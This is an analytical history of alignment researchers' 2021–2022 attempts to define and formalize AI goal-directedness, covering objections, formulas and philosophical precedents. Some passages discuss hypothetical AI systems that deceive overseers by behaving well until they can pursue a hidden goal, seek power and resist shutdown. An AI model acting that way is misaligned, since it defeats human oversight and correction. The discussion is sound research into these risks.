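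A good reason to prefer formal definitions is that readers can check whether they pass a test. An informal definition can pass because its author said something encouraging about the subject, as Dennett did about adaptable thermostats. The reviewers could find a gap in Kosoy's account of explainability only because she had written down exactly what *g* requires, and a commenter could try to break it with a contrived utility function. A pass for Kosoy's definition is therefore worth more than a pass for Dennett's. If the reviewers reasoned this way, though, they should have made precision a sixth test. Fernandez's proposal might have failed it, since the reviewers themselves said that nobody knew how to define the simplicity it depends on.

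## Objections to the review's method and coverage

The reviewers took their tests from what other people had written about goals. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had given feedback on a draft, objected within a day of publication that they should instead look for a definition on which the standard arguments for AI risk make sense. If no such definition existed, he would welcome that result, because it would mean the arguments were wrong.

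Kokotajlo also asked why the review had left out the definition he considered obvious. Its central example is a system that explicitly represents some way the world could be, considers a range of plans for getting there, and acts on one that seems effective. Other systems are goal-directed if they are relevantly similar to that one. Kokotajlo liked this wording because "relevantly" makes people ask why they want to know whether a system is goal-directed.

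Shimi thought this was much the same as Dennett's intentional stance, which compares systems with a perfectly rational one. Kokotajlo replied that Dennett had already chosen the relevant similarities, those that help with prediction, and so had ruled out internal structure. Shah's tic-tac-toe players show the difference. A table with the right moves for every variant of the rules is as predictable as the minimax player, but it doesn't consider any plans.

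Shah had a similar view of the method. He thought the five tests might help people find candidate definitions, but he would choose between the candidates by asking which one made the argument for AI risk work best. He had already told the reviewers that explainability probably couldn't reveal much about risk.

On its own, this rule is too easy to satisfy. Someone could define a goal-directed system as one that would try to disempower humanity if it were clever enough. The step from having a goal to seeking power would then be true by definition, but showing that anyone will build such a system would be just as hard. A useful definition has to make it plausible both that people will build goal-directed systems and that those systems will seek power. Grace's household robot, which tidies by reflex, shows how easily one can be plausible without the other.

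Shimi agreed that the purpose was to make sense of the arguments about risk, but doubted that anyone could do so directly, because proving that *no* property makes the arguments work seemed extremely hard. People who talk about goal-directedness seem to have a cluster of similar ideas in mind, so he proposed formalizing that cluster and then checking whether the arguments work for it. If they didn't, he would count that as strong evidence that they fail in general. He called this approach a bet and predicted that the arguments would work.

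Kokotajlo answered that it would be better to try hard to find a concept that makes the arguments work. Even if the arguments failed for Shimi's concept, he wouldn't be fully satisfied until someone had tried to find one that worked. That seems right, because an argument that fails for a definition made to fit chess players and thermostats may only need a stricter definition.

### The forward and backward approaches

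Shimi set out a fuller reply in a post of 19 January 2021, the day after the review appeared. The *forward approach* starts from people's intuitions about goals and works towards a definition. The *backward approach* starts from the arguments that use the concept and asks what it would have to be for them to work. Shimi had originally planned to pursue both and expected them to meet in the middle, but had dropped the backward approach without ever writing down why. The reasoning goes like this:

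1. Take an argument about AI risk that depends on goal-directedness. Shimi chose Stephen Omohundro's argument that AI systems with very different goals will share certain drives.
2. Ask which property of goal-directed systems the argument uses. Omohundro's first drive is self-improvement, and the property is that a goal-directed system will do things that clearly make it better at reaching its goal.
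3. Do the same for the next drive, which is rationality. The property is again that the system tries to get better at accomplishing its goals.
4. Shimi found the same property behind Omohundro's other drives and, as far as he knew, behind every argument about AI risk that uses goal-directedness.
5. This property is what the forward approach was already trying to formalize, so the backward approach only leads back to the intuitions.

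Shimi concluded that one should first propose a definition, then test it against the intuitions, and only then test it against the arguments about risk. He allowed that a quite different concept might tie those arguments together.

The last step of the reasoning is weak. Omohundro's drives rely on one intuition, that a system with a goal tries to get better at reaching it. The reviewers had collected five groups of intuitions, and the argument about self-improvement does not require, for example, that a goal should explain a system better than its mechanism does. Starting from the arguments therefore recovers only some of the intuitions, and Kokotajlo and Shah wanted to know which.

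### Ngo's objections and what Shimi conceded

Ngo objected that a definition should help people use a system's training to predict what it will do before anyone has seen it act. Dennett's stance is a way to predict what an existing system will do from what it has done so far. Nobody had an artificial general intelligence (AGI) to observe, so the question of whether AGIs will have goals had to be about how goals emerge. Observed behavior could also mislead, because a deceptive system would behave well while people were watching. And if a dangerous system did appear, its makers would need to know where its goals came from to train the next one differently.

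Shimi agreed with this last point, but denied that explainability is only about observed behavior. He hoped for a definition that people could check by examining a system's insides, which might even let them steer the system away from deception during training. But he wanted to settle the definition before studying training. Ngo thought researchers had to do both together, adjusting a tentative definition as they found examples and counterexamples. He also wanted examples that people could build, unlike Blockhead, an imaginary machine that converses by looking up every reply in a vast table.

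In a comment on Shimi's post, Ngo argued that the forward and backward approaches aren't really distinct. A forward approach that uses only intuitions about humans will probably miss important ideas, and one that uses intuitions about superintelligences is already close to the backward approach. Ngo also thought it was bad philosophy to look for a fundamental property at all. Tables and democracy have no formal definition, and we shouldn't expect agency to have one. It is often better to treat such a concept as a loose cluster of traits, work out which are most useful to include, and then do the same for each trait. Philosophers call this *conceptual engineering*, because it aims to improve a concept for some use instead of describing how people already use it.

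Ngo's own plan starts from the premise that people could build AGIs that are dangerous in a way that intuitively involves agency. These AGIs would share some kinds of thinking, such as making long-term plans. Researchers could look for traits that add a lot to the danger but little to the AGIs' capabilities, then design training that prevents those traits from arising.

Shimi gave up the distinction between forward and backward in response to Ngo, saying it had been getting shakier by the day. He also conceded a point to Kokotajlo, who had worried that testing definitions against intuitions might rule out some that work perfectly well for the arguments about risk. Kokotajlo thought intuitions should guide the search but not serve as a test. Shimi replied that they seemed to agree, and that a definition need not fit every intuition if it applied to those arguments. On this view, a definition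 that fails one of the five tests may still be the right one.

They still disagreed about whether there is a core concept to find. Shimi thought there probably was one, close to human goal-directedness, and that finding it first and then adapting it to alignment would be more efficient. He wanted to follow the example of Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who has worked on philosophers' puzzles about knowledge and causation. Halpern formalizes the core idea and then adjusts it to the problem at hand, even if the result looks odd by the standards of ordinary language. In the comment Shimi was answering, Ngo had warned that anyone still looking for a fundamental property would have to deal with the problems of embedded agency, which arise because a real agent is part of the world it acts on.

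Shimi later went further. In *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness*, he admitted that he had been wrong about the backward approach, and credited the researcher John Wentworth with pushing him to start from a concept's uses. Ignoring them had led him into tangents with no way to check whether they were relevant. He now derived requirements from four uses:

- Only highly goal-directed systems should have convergent subgoals such as self-preservation, though not all of them need to.
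- The concept should cover systems that are competent but not optimal. AlphaGo was very good at Go without playing perfectly, and people probably can't build optimal policies for real-world tasks any time soon.
- The warnings about mesa-optimizers should apply to any goal-directed system, including one with no explicit goal or internal search.
- Approval-directed agents should turn out to be less goal-directed than pure maximizers.

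Unlike the five tests, each of these makes clear what the definition is for. The first would rule out any definition under which a system could be barely goal-directed and still resist being switched off.

### Would the two methods choose different definitions?

Far-sightedness is a good test case. Imagine a robot that can either clean today, which earns it 1 point, or spend the day building a helper, which earns nothing. With a helper it earns 2 points on every later day. Its discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a point tomorrow is worth to it today. The two plans are then worth

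```
Clean every day:     1 + γ + γ² + ...     = 1/(1 − γ)
Build, then clean:   0 + 2γ + 2γ² + ...   = 2γ/(1 − γ)
```

The robot builds the helper if γ is above 0.5. At γ = 0.9, cleaning is worth 10 and building is worth 18, so it builds. At γ = 0.4, cleaning is worth about 1.7 and building about 1.3, so it goes on cleaning. Two robots that differ only in having these two values of γ could run the same program and pursue their objectives equally efficiently, but only the one that builds would acquire resources. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* drops the far-sightedness test for this sort of reason, which is that far-sighted agents are more dangerous but not more goal-directed.

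Someone who collected intuitions from psychologists and from Dennett would call both robots goal-directed. Kokotajlo's method gives a different answer because it requires a definition that makes the argument for risk work. The argument in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* is explicitly about long-term plans and doesn't work for the short-sighted robot, so the definition must exclude that robot or rank it lower. Ngo's criteria do this by including scale, but under Kosoy's formula a short-sighted agent can in principle score as high as a far-sighted one. The two methods can therefore lead to different definitions, and the reviewers' preference for Kosoy's formula over Ngo's criteria is hard to justify using Kokotajlo's method.

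The review did not rely purely on the forward approach. The reviewers themselves say that the far-sightedness test probably reflects alignment writers' worries about danger, which would make it in effect a product of the backward approach.

One could also leave far-sightedness out of the definition and add it to the argument as a separate premise, so that the danger comes from systems that are both goal-directed and far-sighted. The argument is just as strong, and Shimi's later requirement about convergent subgoals allows this, because it doesn't require every goal-directed system to have them. It also suits Ngo's plan, since engineers who want to remove one dangerous trait need to tell it apart from the others. However, removing far-sightedness might make a system less useful, as with the short-sighted robot, which ends up doing half as much cleaning.

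### The cybernetics paper of 1943

Another commenter thought that goal-directedness overlapped with the philosophical topic of *telos*, or purpose, and with Martin Heidegger's notion of care. Shimi had tried reading about Heidegger, hadn't understood any of it, and asked for better pointers. The commenter suggested *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow (1943). As Andrew Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. It became central to the founding of cybernetics, which studied control in machines and living things together.

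Rosenblueth and colleagues separated the study of how an object's outputs relate to its inputs from the study of its internal organization, much as forum writers later separated behavioral from structural definitions. They called behavior purposeful if one can interpret it as directed at some final condition. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful in this sense, but a clock isn't, because although its maker had a purpose, the clock isn't moving towards any final condition.

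They thought that purposeful behavior generally needs *negative feedback*, in which a system corrects its behavior according to its remaining distance from the goal. The correction can go wrong, as when a machine chasing a moving light overshoots, turns back too hard, overshoots by more, and misses altogether. Similarly, when patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, lift a glass of water, their hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth.

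The paper also ranks behavior by how much prediction it needs. An amoeba just follows whatever attracts it, without predicting anything. A cat runs to where the mouse is going to be, which is first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower must also foresee the stone's path. This ranking is a partial precedent for the far-sightedness test, but it counts how many things a system must forecast rather than how far ahead, and even a second-order prediction may look only a second ahead. The reviewers' statement that far-sightedness comes almost entirely from alignment writing is therefore fairly accurate.

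### Goals that a system never reaches

Philosophers spent decades on the problems the review raised. Matthew Tugby's *The property of goal-directedness* (2024) describes how R. B. Braithwaite, Ernest Nagel and others tried to define goal-directedness without mentioning goals or intentions. They settled on two conditions, plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic if it reaches the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and persistent if it corrects for disturbances that would otherwise stop it. A falcon is both, since it heads for its prey from anywhere in the field and changes course when the prey moves.

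These conditions would have helped with the third test, which requires a "suitable definition of generalization" but doesn't provide one. They also distinguish abilities that the test treats as one. A driver who has memorized a route to work from every street in town is plastic, but if she can't cope with a closed road, she isn't persistent.

A marble in a bowl is a difficult case because it rolls to the bottom from any starting point and returns there after a push. Nagel added a further condition to exclude it, which Samir Okasha's *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022) calls somewhat obscure. The explainability test gave the reviewers a better way to exclude the marble, since gravity explains its motion at least as well as a desire to be at the bottom does.

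The reviewers had no such answer to the problem of failure. Theories like Braithwaite's attribute a goal to a system because similar systems have reached it before, so they have trouble explaining goals that systems rarely or never reach. In Israel Scheffler's 1963 example, a cat crouches at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. It may be waiting for a mouse, but its behavior fits other goals just as well. Using a designer's intentions to identify a machine's goal explains one kind of purpose by another, and it can give the wrong answer. Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out in 1950 that a weapon could be organized to kill innocent people even though its designer never intended that. Alignment researchers have the same worry about mesa-optimizers.

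The natural solution is to ask what the cat *would* do. It is trying to catch a mouse if it would catch one that appeared. Tugby collects cases in which conditions of this form give the wrong answer:

| Case | Goal in question | Has the goal? | Would reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat's owner would distract it with salmon as soon as a mouse appeared | Catching a mouse | Yes | No |
| A bird of prey attacks where strange shadows always confuse it | Killing prey | Yes | No |
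| A bird of prey tries to kill but always just wounds | Wounding prey | No | Yes |
| The cat is waiting for a mouse but would go after a bowl of cream | Getting cream | No | Yes |

One could add "unless something gets in the way", but then one has to define what counts as an obstacle. A complete list might never end. If an obstacle is whatever stops the cat, the condition is true whether or not the cat would catch the mouse.

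Formal definitions like Kosoy's partly avoid this problem. A policy covers what a system would do in every situation, and expected utility averages over situations, so what the system does in one unlikely situation makes little difference. The philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman made a similar proposal about dispositions, under which a glass is fragile if it would break in a suitable proportion of cases. But someone has to choose the proportion, or in Kosoy's case the prior, and her definition lets the observer use any prior that makes the policy look intelligent.

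Tugby suggests abandoning the attempt to reduce goal-directedness to facts about what a system would do. Goal-directedness may be a real property of the system, like a disposition, that explains those facts and comes in degrees. A system could then have a goal and never achieve it, just as a glass can be fragile and never break. This view doesn't help identify which goal a given system has.

### Real property or human projection

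Okasha thinks purely behavioral accounts have arguably failed. None can at once exclude the marble, pick out a single goal, and allow for a goal the system can't reach, as when a salmon's native stream has dried up. He thinks goal-directed systems may share something internal, most promisingly a state that represents the goal and helps produce the behavior, or they may have nothing in common except that they remind people of someone trying to do something. Rajcic and Søgaard reach a similarly skeptical conclusion about AI systems and suggest modeling goal-directedness as something that emerges from several agents interacting.

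Okasha illustrates the danger of projection with *Portia* spiders, which take long detours around obstacles to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it. Experiments showed that the spiders follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view, though they seem to study the ground and plan a route. An observer who credited them with a plan would misunderstand them but still often predict their paths correctly. Those predictions might be badly wrong where the lines were misleading. The explainability test requires predictive power, so its result depends greatly on which situations the observer tries.

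The review's third test for goal-directedness mentions only changes in the environment, which leaves out changes in what an outcome is worth. Psychologists are more exact about which changes to test. Anthony Dickinson, who studies learning in animals, counts an action as goal-directed only if it depends on whether the animal still wants the outcome and on whether the action still causes it. If a rat has learned to press a lever for food and keeps pressing after the experimenter makes the food unappealing, it is acting from habit. Okasha considers the requirement about causes too strict, though Dickinson argues that rats meet it. Shah's reversed tic-tac-toe is almost the same experiment as the one with the lever, because three in a row becomes worthless and the player that follows a table of moves still plays for it.

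The reviewers could not have read Tugby or Okasha, who wrote later, but most of the cases these two discuss date from between the 1940s and the 1990s. Okasha notes that contemporary philosophers of biology write relatively little about goal-directedness and focus on function instead, which may be why the reviewers didn't come across the older debate. That debate would have been most useful for the tests about goals and competence. The first test restricts what may count as a goal, but mice and cream are both ordinary goals, and no test requires a definition to settle which of them the cat has. The fifth test requires a minimum of success because observers can't tell what goal a very incompetent system has. That concerns how observers identify a goal, not what it is for a system to have one, and Okasha accuses Nagel of the same confusion.

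This gap is serious for alignment because a deceptive system waiting for an opportunity to pursue its real goal has never achieved that goal and, like the bird that always wounds, acts as if it had a different one. A sixth test could have required a definition to identify the real goal in such cases. Ngo's criteria would have been the most likely to pass, because they allow an observer to look inside the system.

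## How the authors tried to turn the tests into formulas, 2021–2022

Most of the five tests require some quality, such as generalization or efficiency, to increase with goal-directedness, but give no way to measure that quality. Adam Shimi tried to supply formulas for this in March 2021, two months after the review. He first presented them as a definition of goal-directedness, then rewrote the post as *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* and claimed instead that a few numbers capture everything about a system's behavior that matters for questions about its goals.

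### Four numbers for each goal

Shimi's formulas apply to a program that receives observations and chooses actions in a finite collection of artificial environments. Each environment is deterministic and has finitely many states. Shimi assumed that an observer knows what the program would do from every starting state in every environment. Nobody knows this about a real system, but he wanted to settle what to measure before working out how to measure it.

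A goal specifies a set of target states in each environment, such as all the states in which a robot is at its charger. Shimi admitted that this form is limited. In an example from Ngo, an author wants someone to read a certain book every year for a thousand years, which is hard to express as a set of states to reach. A goal must also have a lower Kolmogorov complexity than the program itself. This rules out "end up wherever this program ends up", because any description of that goal has to include the program. The complexity limit serves as the review's first test, on what counts as a goal.

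Each permitted goal then gets four numbers between 0 and 1:

- **Complexity** is 1 − 1/K, where K is the goal's Kolmogorov complexity, so a 10-bit goal gets 0.9 and a 100-bit goal gets 0.99. Shimi used it only to compare goals that did about equally well on the other numbers.
- **Generalization** is how often the program reaches the goal, with a deduction if the goal is easy to reach by accident.
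- **Efficiency** is the smallest possible number of steps divided by the number the program takes, averaged over the cases in which it gets there.
- **Explainability** is how well the program's actions match those favored by a policy trained to reach the goal. That policy need not be optimal, but it must do some number of times better than random moves. Shimi had no idea how to choose the number.

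The last three correspond to three of the five tests. Shimi left out far-sightedness and didn't explain why. It would be hard to express in this setup, since a program does better by reaching a target state in fewer steps, and nothing represents how much weight the program gives to the distant future.

Suppose the program controls a cleaning robot, the goal is to be at the charger, and there are three buildings with four starting points each. The deduction for easy goals is 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of steps after which a robot moving at random would very probably be at the charger. Shimi didn't yet know how high that probability should be.

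| Building | Reaches the charger from | Route | *t* | Success rate minus 1/*t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment | 4 of 4 starting points | Shortest possible | 20 | 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 |
| Office | 3 of 4 | Twice the shortest | 50 | 0.75 − 0.02 = 0.73 |
| Warehouse | 0 of 4 | | 100 | 0 − 0.01 = −0.01 |

Generalization is the average of the last column, about 0.56. Efficiency is the average of 1 and 0.5, which is 0.75. The warehouse doesn't affect efficiency because the robot never reaches the charger there.

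This separates how often the robot succeeds from how fast it is, but the generalization score is little more than a success rate. The reviewers had distinguished the ability to adapt from the ability to succeed, and wanted only a minimum ability to succeed. In the warehouse, a robot that heads straight for the charger but can't climb over a doorstep gets the same generalization score as one that drives in circles.

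For the explainability test, Shimi also needed a comparison with mechanical explanations. He considered simple programs that imitate the system and chose the one that correctly predicts the most actions. If the charger goal has an explainability of 0.8 and the rule "follow the left-hand wall" predicts 90% of the robot's moves, the difference is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, so the rule explains the robot slightly better.

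Shimi hoped that the numbers would help with practical questions, such as whether a system has one clear goal. He suggested comparing generalization scores and accepting a goal as the system's own if it scored far higher than the runner-up, perhaps twice as high. The answer can depend on which environments the observer includes. The agent that learned to collect keys also opened chests in training, so "have keys" and "open chests" would get similar scores in the training environments. Only environments with plenty of spare keys would give "have keys" the higher score.

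### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth's first complaint was about the term "sufficient statistics". A statistic is sufficient if it contains all the information in some data that bears on a question. If someone flips a coin 100 times to estimate how biased it is, the number of heads is sufficient, because the order of the flips adds nothing. To call the four numbers sufficient, Shimi would have had to show that nothing else about a system could bear on how goal-directed it is, but Shimi argued only that the numbers were relevant.

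Wentworth thought such an argument would also have shown whether the formulas were the right ones. They used maximums and averages for no stated reason, and a weighted average or a logarithm might have worked as well. Shimi replied that he knew what the term meant, which probably put him more at fault, and that he had no argument that the numbers were literally sufficient. He still thought it was productive to make the claim and see whether any question about goals needed more than those numbers.

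Wentworth replied with an example from the explainability formula. At each step, the formula measures how far the chosen action falls short of the best one:

```
deviation = (value of best action − value of chosen action) / value of best action
```

Suppose the best action has a value of 1 and the system chooses one with a value of 0. The deviation is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the worst possible match. Adding 9 to both values doesn't change the preferences, because an agent that prefers 10 to 9 makes the same choice as one that prefers 1 to 0. But the deviation falls to (10 − 9)/10 = 0.1, so the goal now seems to explain the same action very well. Adding 999 instead would reduce the deviation to 0.001.

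The problem is worse in Shimi's own setup. His trained policies lose a point for every step spent outside the goal, so the values are never positive. If the best move leads to the charger and loses 2 points, while the chosen move loses 4, the deviation is (−2 + 4)/(−2) = −1, but a distance can't be negative. Adding a large enough constant would make the values positive, but the deviation would then depend on the constant. Adding 5 gives 0.67 and adding 10 gives 0.25.

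This fault is easy to repair, and adding a constant to a goal doesn't change the measure that MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024. One repair is to divide by the gap between the best and worst actions. But then a mistake that adds one step can count as much as one that adds a hundred, if each is the worst choice available. Wentworth had warned Shimi not to get too caught up in the one example. If several formulas seem equally plausible but give different answers, at least one of them must be wrong, and nobody yet understands the concept well enough to measure it. A formula is only a proxy until someone can justify every detail of it. It may work well until someone optimizes for it, when Goodhart's law applies. For example, a search for the goal that best explains a system could succeed just by adding large constants to goals.

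After a private conversation, Shimi wrote in the thread that he agreed. He compared the requirements on a definition to a set of equations. If the equations have many solutions, it is misleading to call one of them *the* solution. The same applies to the review's tests. Any formula that goes up with efficiency meets the requirement that efficiency should increase with goal-directedness, so a definition can pass all the tests and still be an arbitrary choice.

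Shimi also wrote that he had been working on arguments for generalization, explainability and efficiency that would leave only one solution. No title on LessWrong's list of posts about goal-directedness matches that plan. The follow-up that did appear, Wentworth's *What's So Bad About Ad-Hoc Mathematical Definitions?* (2021), describes hypothetical engineers in the early twentieth century who must make sure that an enemy can learn nothing about a secret message *X* from a visible signal *Y*. They measure information by correlation and design a system in which *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated, but the enemy still reads the messages.

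For example, let *X* be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let *Y* be its square. The correlation is zero, because a *Y* of 1 is equally likely to come from −1 or 1. Yet anyone who sees *Y* knows whether *X* is 0. Claude Shannon's mutual information detects this leak. It is the average number of bits a sender saves in communicating *X* when the receiver already knows *Y*. Sending *X* takes about 1.58 bits, or 0.67 if the receiver knows *Y*, so *Y* reveals about 0.92 bits. Unlike correlation, mutual information is supported by an argument that it measures what the engineers care about.

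A commenter questioned whether even Shannon's measure captures the intuitive idea. Applying a cryptographic scrambling function to a large random number and to that number plus one produces two outputs that share a great deal of mutual information, but nobody with realistic computing power could find the connection. Mutual information is therefore the right measure for guarding against an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power, but perhaps too strict for an ordinary one. If even this model definition suits only certain uses, a search for the one correct formula for goal-directedness should probably start from what people want to use it for. Kokotajlo had argued much the same in January.

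### Whether the numbers relate to safety

Another critic of the March post referred to *Counterfactual Planning* as "my paper", which identifies the critic as Koen Holtman. Holtman asked whether a lower number was supposed to mean a safer system, and couldn't see any connection between the formulas and the worry that an AI system will turn against people. Holtman also found Shah's idea of goal-directedness puzzling. Shah associates less goal-directedness with more safety, but also considers a system less goal-directed if its behavior in new situations is hard to predict from any goal, which doesn't sound safe. Holtman was happy to call every AI agent goal-directed, since people build agents to pursue some goal.

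Shimi replied that "less goal-directed" means "safer" only for certain dangers. A system without goals is less likely to steal money to buy hardware and hire thugs so that nobody can switch it off. It may still do unexpected and harmful things, as when a self-driving car mistakes a person for part of the road. Shimi thought that a system with one goal far ahead of all others on generalization was more likely to present the first kind of danger. He offered this as one example of a link between the formulas and danger, and said that he was still working on others.

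The cleaning robot's scores of 0.56 and 0.75 don't show whether it would resist being switched off. An observer could learn that only if some of the buildings had an off switch, and only by looking at what the robot did near the switch rather than at its average score.

Holtman suggested three other things to measure: whether a system has any incentive to control a given part of its surroundings, how much power it has, and how far ahead it plans. Holtman thought only the last resembled goal-directedness at all, and Shimi had dropped that test.

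### Shimi's second thoughts

Shimi published three posts in August 2021 that revised his approach. In *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion*, he used his March formulas as an example of "obsessive formalization", in which a researcher rushes to write down a formula and then studies it instead of the idea. Shimi had a doctorate in theoretical computer science, and mathematics felt more like real work to him than talking did. Once he had something formal, he was relieved to explore its properties and easily forgot to check that it still fitted the concept.

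He was still working on formulas. He recommended imagining that a formalization is wrong and looking for where it fails, and he had recently been looking for cases where his current version barely distinguished a goal from its opposite. He also recommended refusing to write any mathematics for a while, an idea he took from the researcher Scott Garrabrant, and building several toy models that contradict each other, so that nobody can settle on a favorite. A commenter advised having at least three uses in mind before formalizing a concept, and compared this to finding a point on a map by triangulation.

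*Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness* suggested research for each of the four uses it described. For example, to learn how goal-directedness relates to self-preservation, one could list systems that try to preserve themselves and systems that don't, then look for what the first group has in common.

The post also gives a reason to distrust definitions that rely on optimal behavior. If a danger arises only with optimal policies, studying it may be a waste of time, because nobody can build such policies for complicated tasks. If it also arises with competent ones, researchers who look for it only at optimality will notice it too late. This criticism partly applies to the March formulas, which measured efficiency against an optimal policy but allowed explainability to use a trained policy that was just decent. Shimi didn't check the four numbers against the four uses. He found approval-directed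 agents the hardest of the uses. He shared Shah's and Christiano's intuition that these agents are less goal-directed, but hadn't found a convincing argument for it.

A day later, *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* tried to clarify what he had meant by calling goal-directedness behavioral. His point was that researchers couldn't yet tell, from a description of some behavior, whether it is the sort of thing a goal-directed system would do. A structural definition doesn't avoid this question, because any restriction on a system's structure also restricts what it does. He did not mean that a system has no beliefs or desires, or that observers should ignore its insides, and he now saw more value in considering its training data and how it learned.

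Shimi said one way he could be wrong was if nobody could formalize this range of behaviors. A commenter suggested this might be the case because a goal-directed system could temporarily do anything it is physically capable of, for example to deceive people, so perhaps the range excludes nothing. The commenter also suggested some replies, including that limited computing power restricts how well one system can imitate another. Shimi replied that a system must *eventually* act on its goal to achieve it.

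Shimi's formulas assumed an observer who knows the system's complete behavior, but even then the result depends on the environments. A system that deceives people by behaving well at first scores high only if the modeled environment includes those people. Suppose such a system could reach its goal in 10 steps but behaves well for 990 steps first. If the environment is an empty building, its efficiency is 10/1000 = 0.01, and it looks barely directed at the goal. If the environment includes people who would shut down a system that moved too soon, the optimal policy also waits, and the efficiency is 1.

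### Rogers's project

In a January 2022 LessWrong post, Morgan Rogers announced a new project to clarify goal-directedness. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks to humanity's future, paid for the project, and Shimi supervised it. Rogers started from the 2021 review and said its collection of definitions had saved a significant amount of work. Kosoy's formula looked especially useful because it gives a number that might be calculable in toy examples.

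Rogers wanted to test the concept itself as well as the definitions. He or she asked whether intuitions about goal-directedness are consistent, and whether a small change in the environment makes a large difference to how goal-directed a system seems. If it did, Rogers thought, the definition wouldn't be much use. Rogers also expected the concept to break down for very simple systems, since "the ball wants to reach the ground" is about as short as any other description of a falling ball. The eventual aim was to find out whether goal-directedness in itself leads to the catastrophes that people fear, which was the question that had motivated the reviewers.

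Rogers built on one of the five tests, explainability, and also wanted to keep goal-directedness separate from competence. For example, a zebra swimming across a river as fast as it can should count as equally goal-directed whether or not a crocodile catches it.

The first step, in February, was to work out what makes one explanation better than another. Rogers used three criteria: accuracy, how much the explanation predicts, and simplicity. The most developed proposal for the first two treats an explanation as a probability distribution over possible behaviors. In the simplest case, its score is the probability it assigned to what the system actually did. Suppose a building has 100 routes to the exit and a robot takes one of the four shortest. The explanation "it wants to get out quickly" gives each of those four equal probability, so it scores 0.25. Treating all 100 routes as equally likely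 scores 0.01. A mechanical rule that predicts the exact route scores 1, but may take much longer to state.

Rogers therefore imagined a graph, still without data, with an explanation's complexity on one axis and its accuracy on the other. For a goal-directed system, the best explanations in terms of goals should become accurate while they are still short, and the best mechanical explanations should have to be longer to be as accurate.

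Simplicity was a problem because which of two explanations is simpler can depend on the language they are written in. For example, in a language whose only operations are "multiply by 8" and "multiply by 3", multiplying by 8 takes one step and multiplying by 9 takes two. If the language has "multiply by 2" instead of "multiply by 8", multiplying by 8 takes three steps and multiplying by 9 still takes two, so the order is reversed. Kolmogorov complexity has the same problem for any pair of short descriptions. Rogers thought it would be strange if a system's goal-directedness depended on such an arbitrary choice, and admitted to needing a much deeper understanding of complexity theory to deal with the problem.

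The other problem was that an agent can pursue a goal badly. Wasps fly into traps baited with sugar water and die there. They presumably want sugar, but a wasp that was good at collecting sugar would stay out of the trap, so most ways of scoring accuracy favor the explanation that the wasp wants to be in the trap. By the same scoring, a chess program that loses most of its games seems to be trying to lose.

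### Explanations in layers

Rogers's answer, posted on LessWrong in March 2022, was to let an explanation include the system's limitations. It starts from the observer's own model of the world and adds four layers:

1. The world as the system takes it to be.
2. The system's goal.
3. What the system knows about its current situation.
4. How well it reasons.

Every layer except the goal has a default that corresponds to perfect rationality, and any departure from it makes the explanation more complex. One departure is enough to explain the wasp's behavior. It wants to bring food home, but it overestimates its chances of getting out of the trap.

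Mistakes about the world can also make sensible behavior look irrational. Suppose sweet berries are worth 2 points to an animal and poisonous ones are worth −100. An observer who can tell them apart sees the animal leave good food on the bush. But if the animal can't tell them apart and one bush in 20 is poisonous, a berry is worth 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 100 = −3.1 points to it on average, so it is right to avoid them all.

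The trouble came with the fourth layer. To describe how a system really reasons, one may have to describe the rules of thumb it uses, and nothing in the framework requires those rules to have much to do with the goal in the second layer. The description of what the system is "actually doing" can replace the goal completely. Rogers drew on an argument by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, who treats behavior as the product of a reward function and a planner that turns rewards into actions. A strong chess player's moves then have at least three explanations:

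- It wants to win and picks the best moves.
- It wants to lose and always picks the worst moves for that purpose.
- It has no preference and just makes these moves.

All three predict the same games, and their complexities differ by at most a fixed amount. Rogers was unsure how to judge explanations in which the planner depends only partly on the goal. With such cases, no single explanation could settle how goal-directed a system is, so Rogers would have to combine many of them into one number, and hadn't decided how. Rogers was not worried that several explanations fit equally well, which is common, or that some involve goals and others don't. The simple graph from February also needed rethinking.

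The March post ends with a conjecture that any behavior can get a nearly perfect explanation if one makes just *one* of the four layers complicated enough and keeps the others as simple as possible. Shah's robot that twitches left, left, right shows what this would mean:

| Complicated layer | Explanation of left, left, right |
|---|---|
| World model | It wants to move right, and in its picture of the world the first two twitches do move it right |
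| Goal | It wants exactly the sequence left, left, right |
| Knowledge | It wants to face a light, and has misleading evidence about where the light is at each moment |
| Reasoning | It wants to move right, and miscalculates how to do so twice |

The second row is Shah's argument that every behavior maximizes some utility function, and Armstrong's argument roughly covers the fourth. Rogers did not prove the other two parts and said the conjecture wasn't yet precise enough to prove.

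If the conjecture is right, the review's first test has a gap. Even with restrictions on what counts as a goal, an observer can make a system look goal-directed with an ordinary goal by attributing suitable beliefs or errors to it. The chess beginner, whose every blunder is efficient given suitable beliefs, is one example. A definition therefore has to penalize complicated beliefs and reasoning too. Kosoy's formula already does this for beliefs through its penalty on the prior. It makes no allowance for poor reasoning, which avoids the problem in the fourth row but gives low scores to systems that try hard and fail.

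### Where the work stopped

Rogers planned to measure the complexity of each layer separately, treating the earlier layers as already known, so that only the complexity each layer adds to an explanation would count. According to LessWrong's list, Rogers published a long post on "tackling complexity" on July 2, 2022, and a shorter one on "relativising complexity" on August 18. Neither received any comments. The list runs to 2026 but contains no later posts by Rogers. The page for the series, *Goal-directedness via explanations*, still describes it as an "ongoing attempt" to formalize goal-directedness, as a foundation for analyzing arguments about AI risk.

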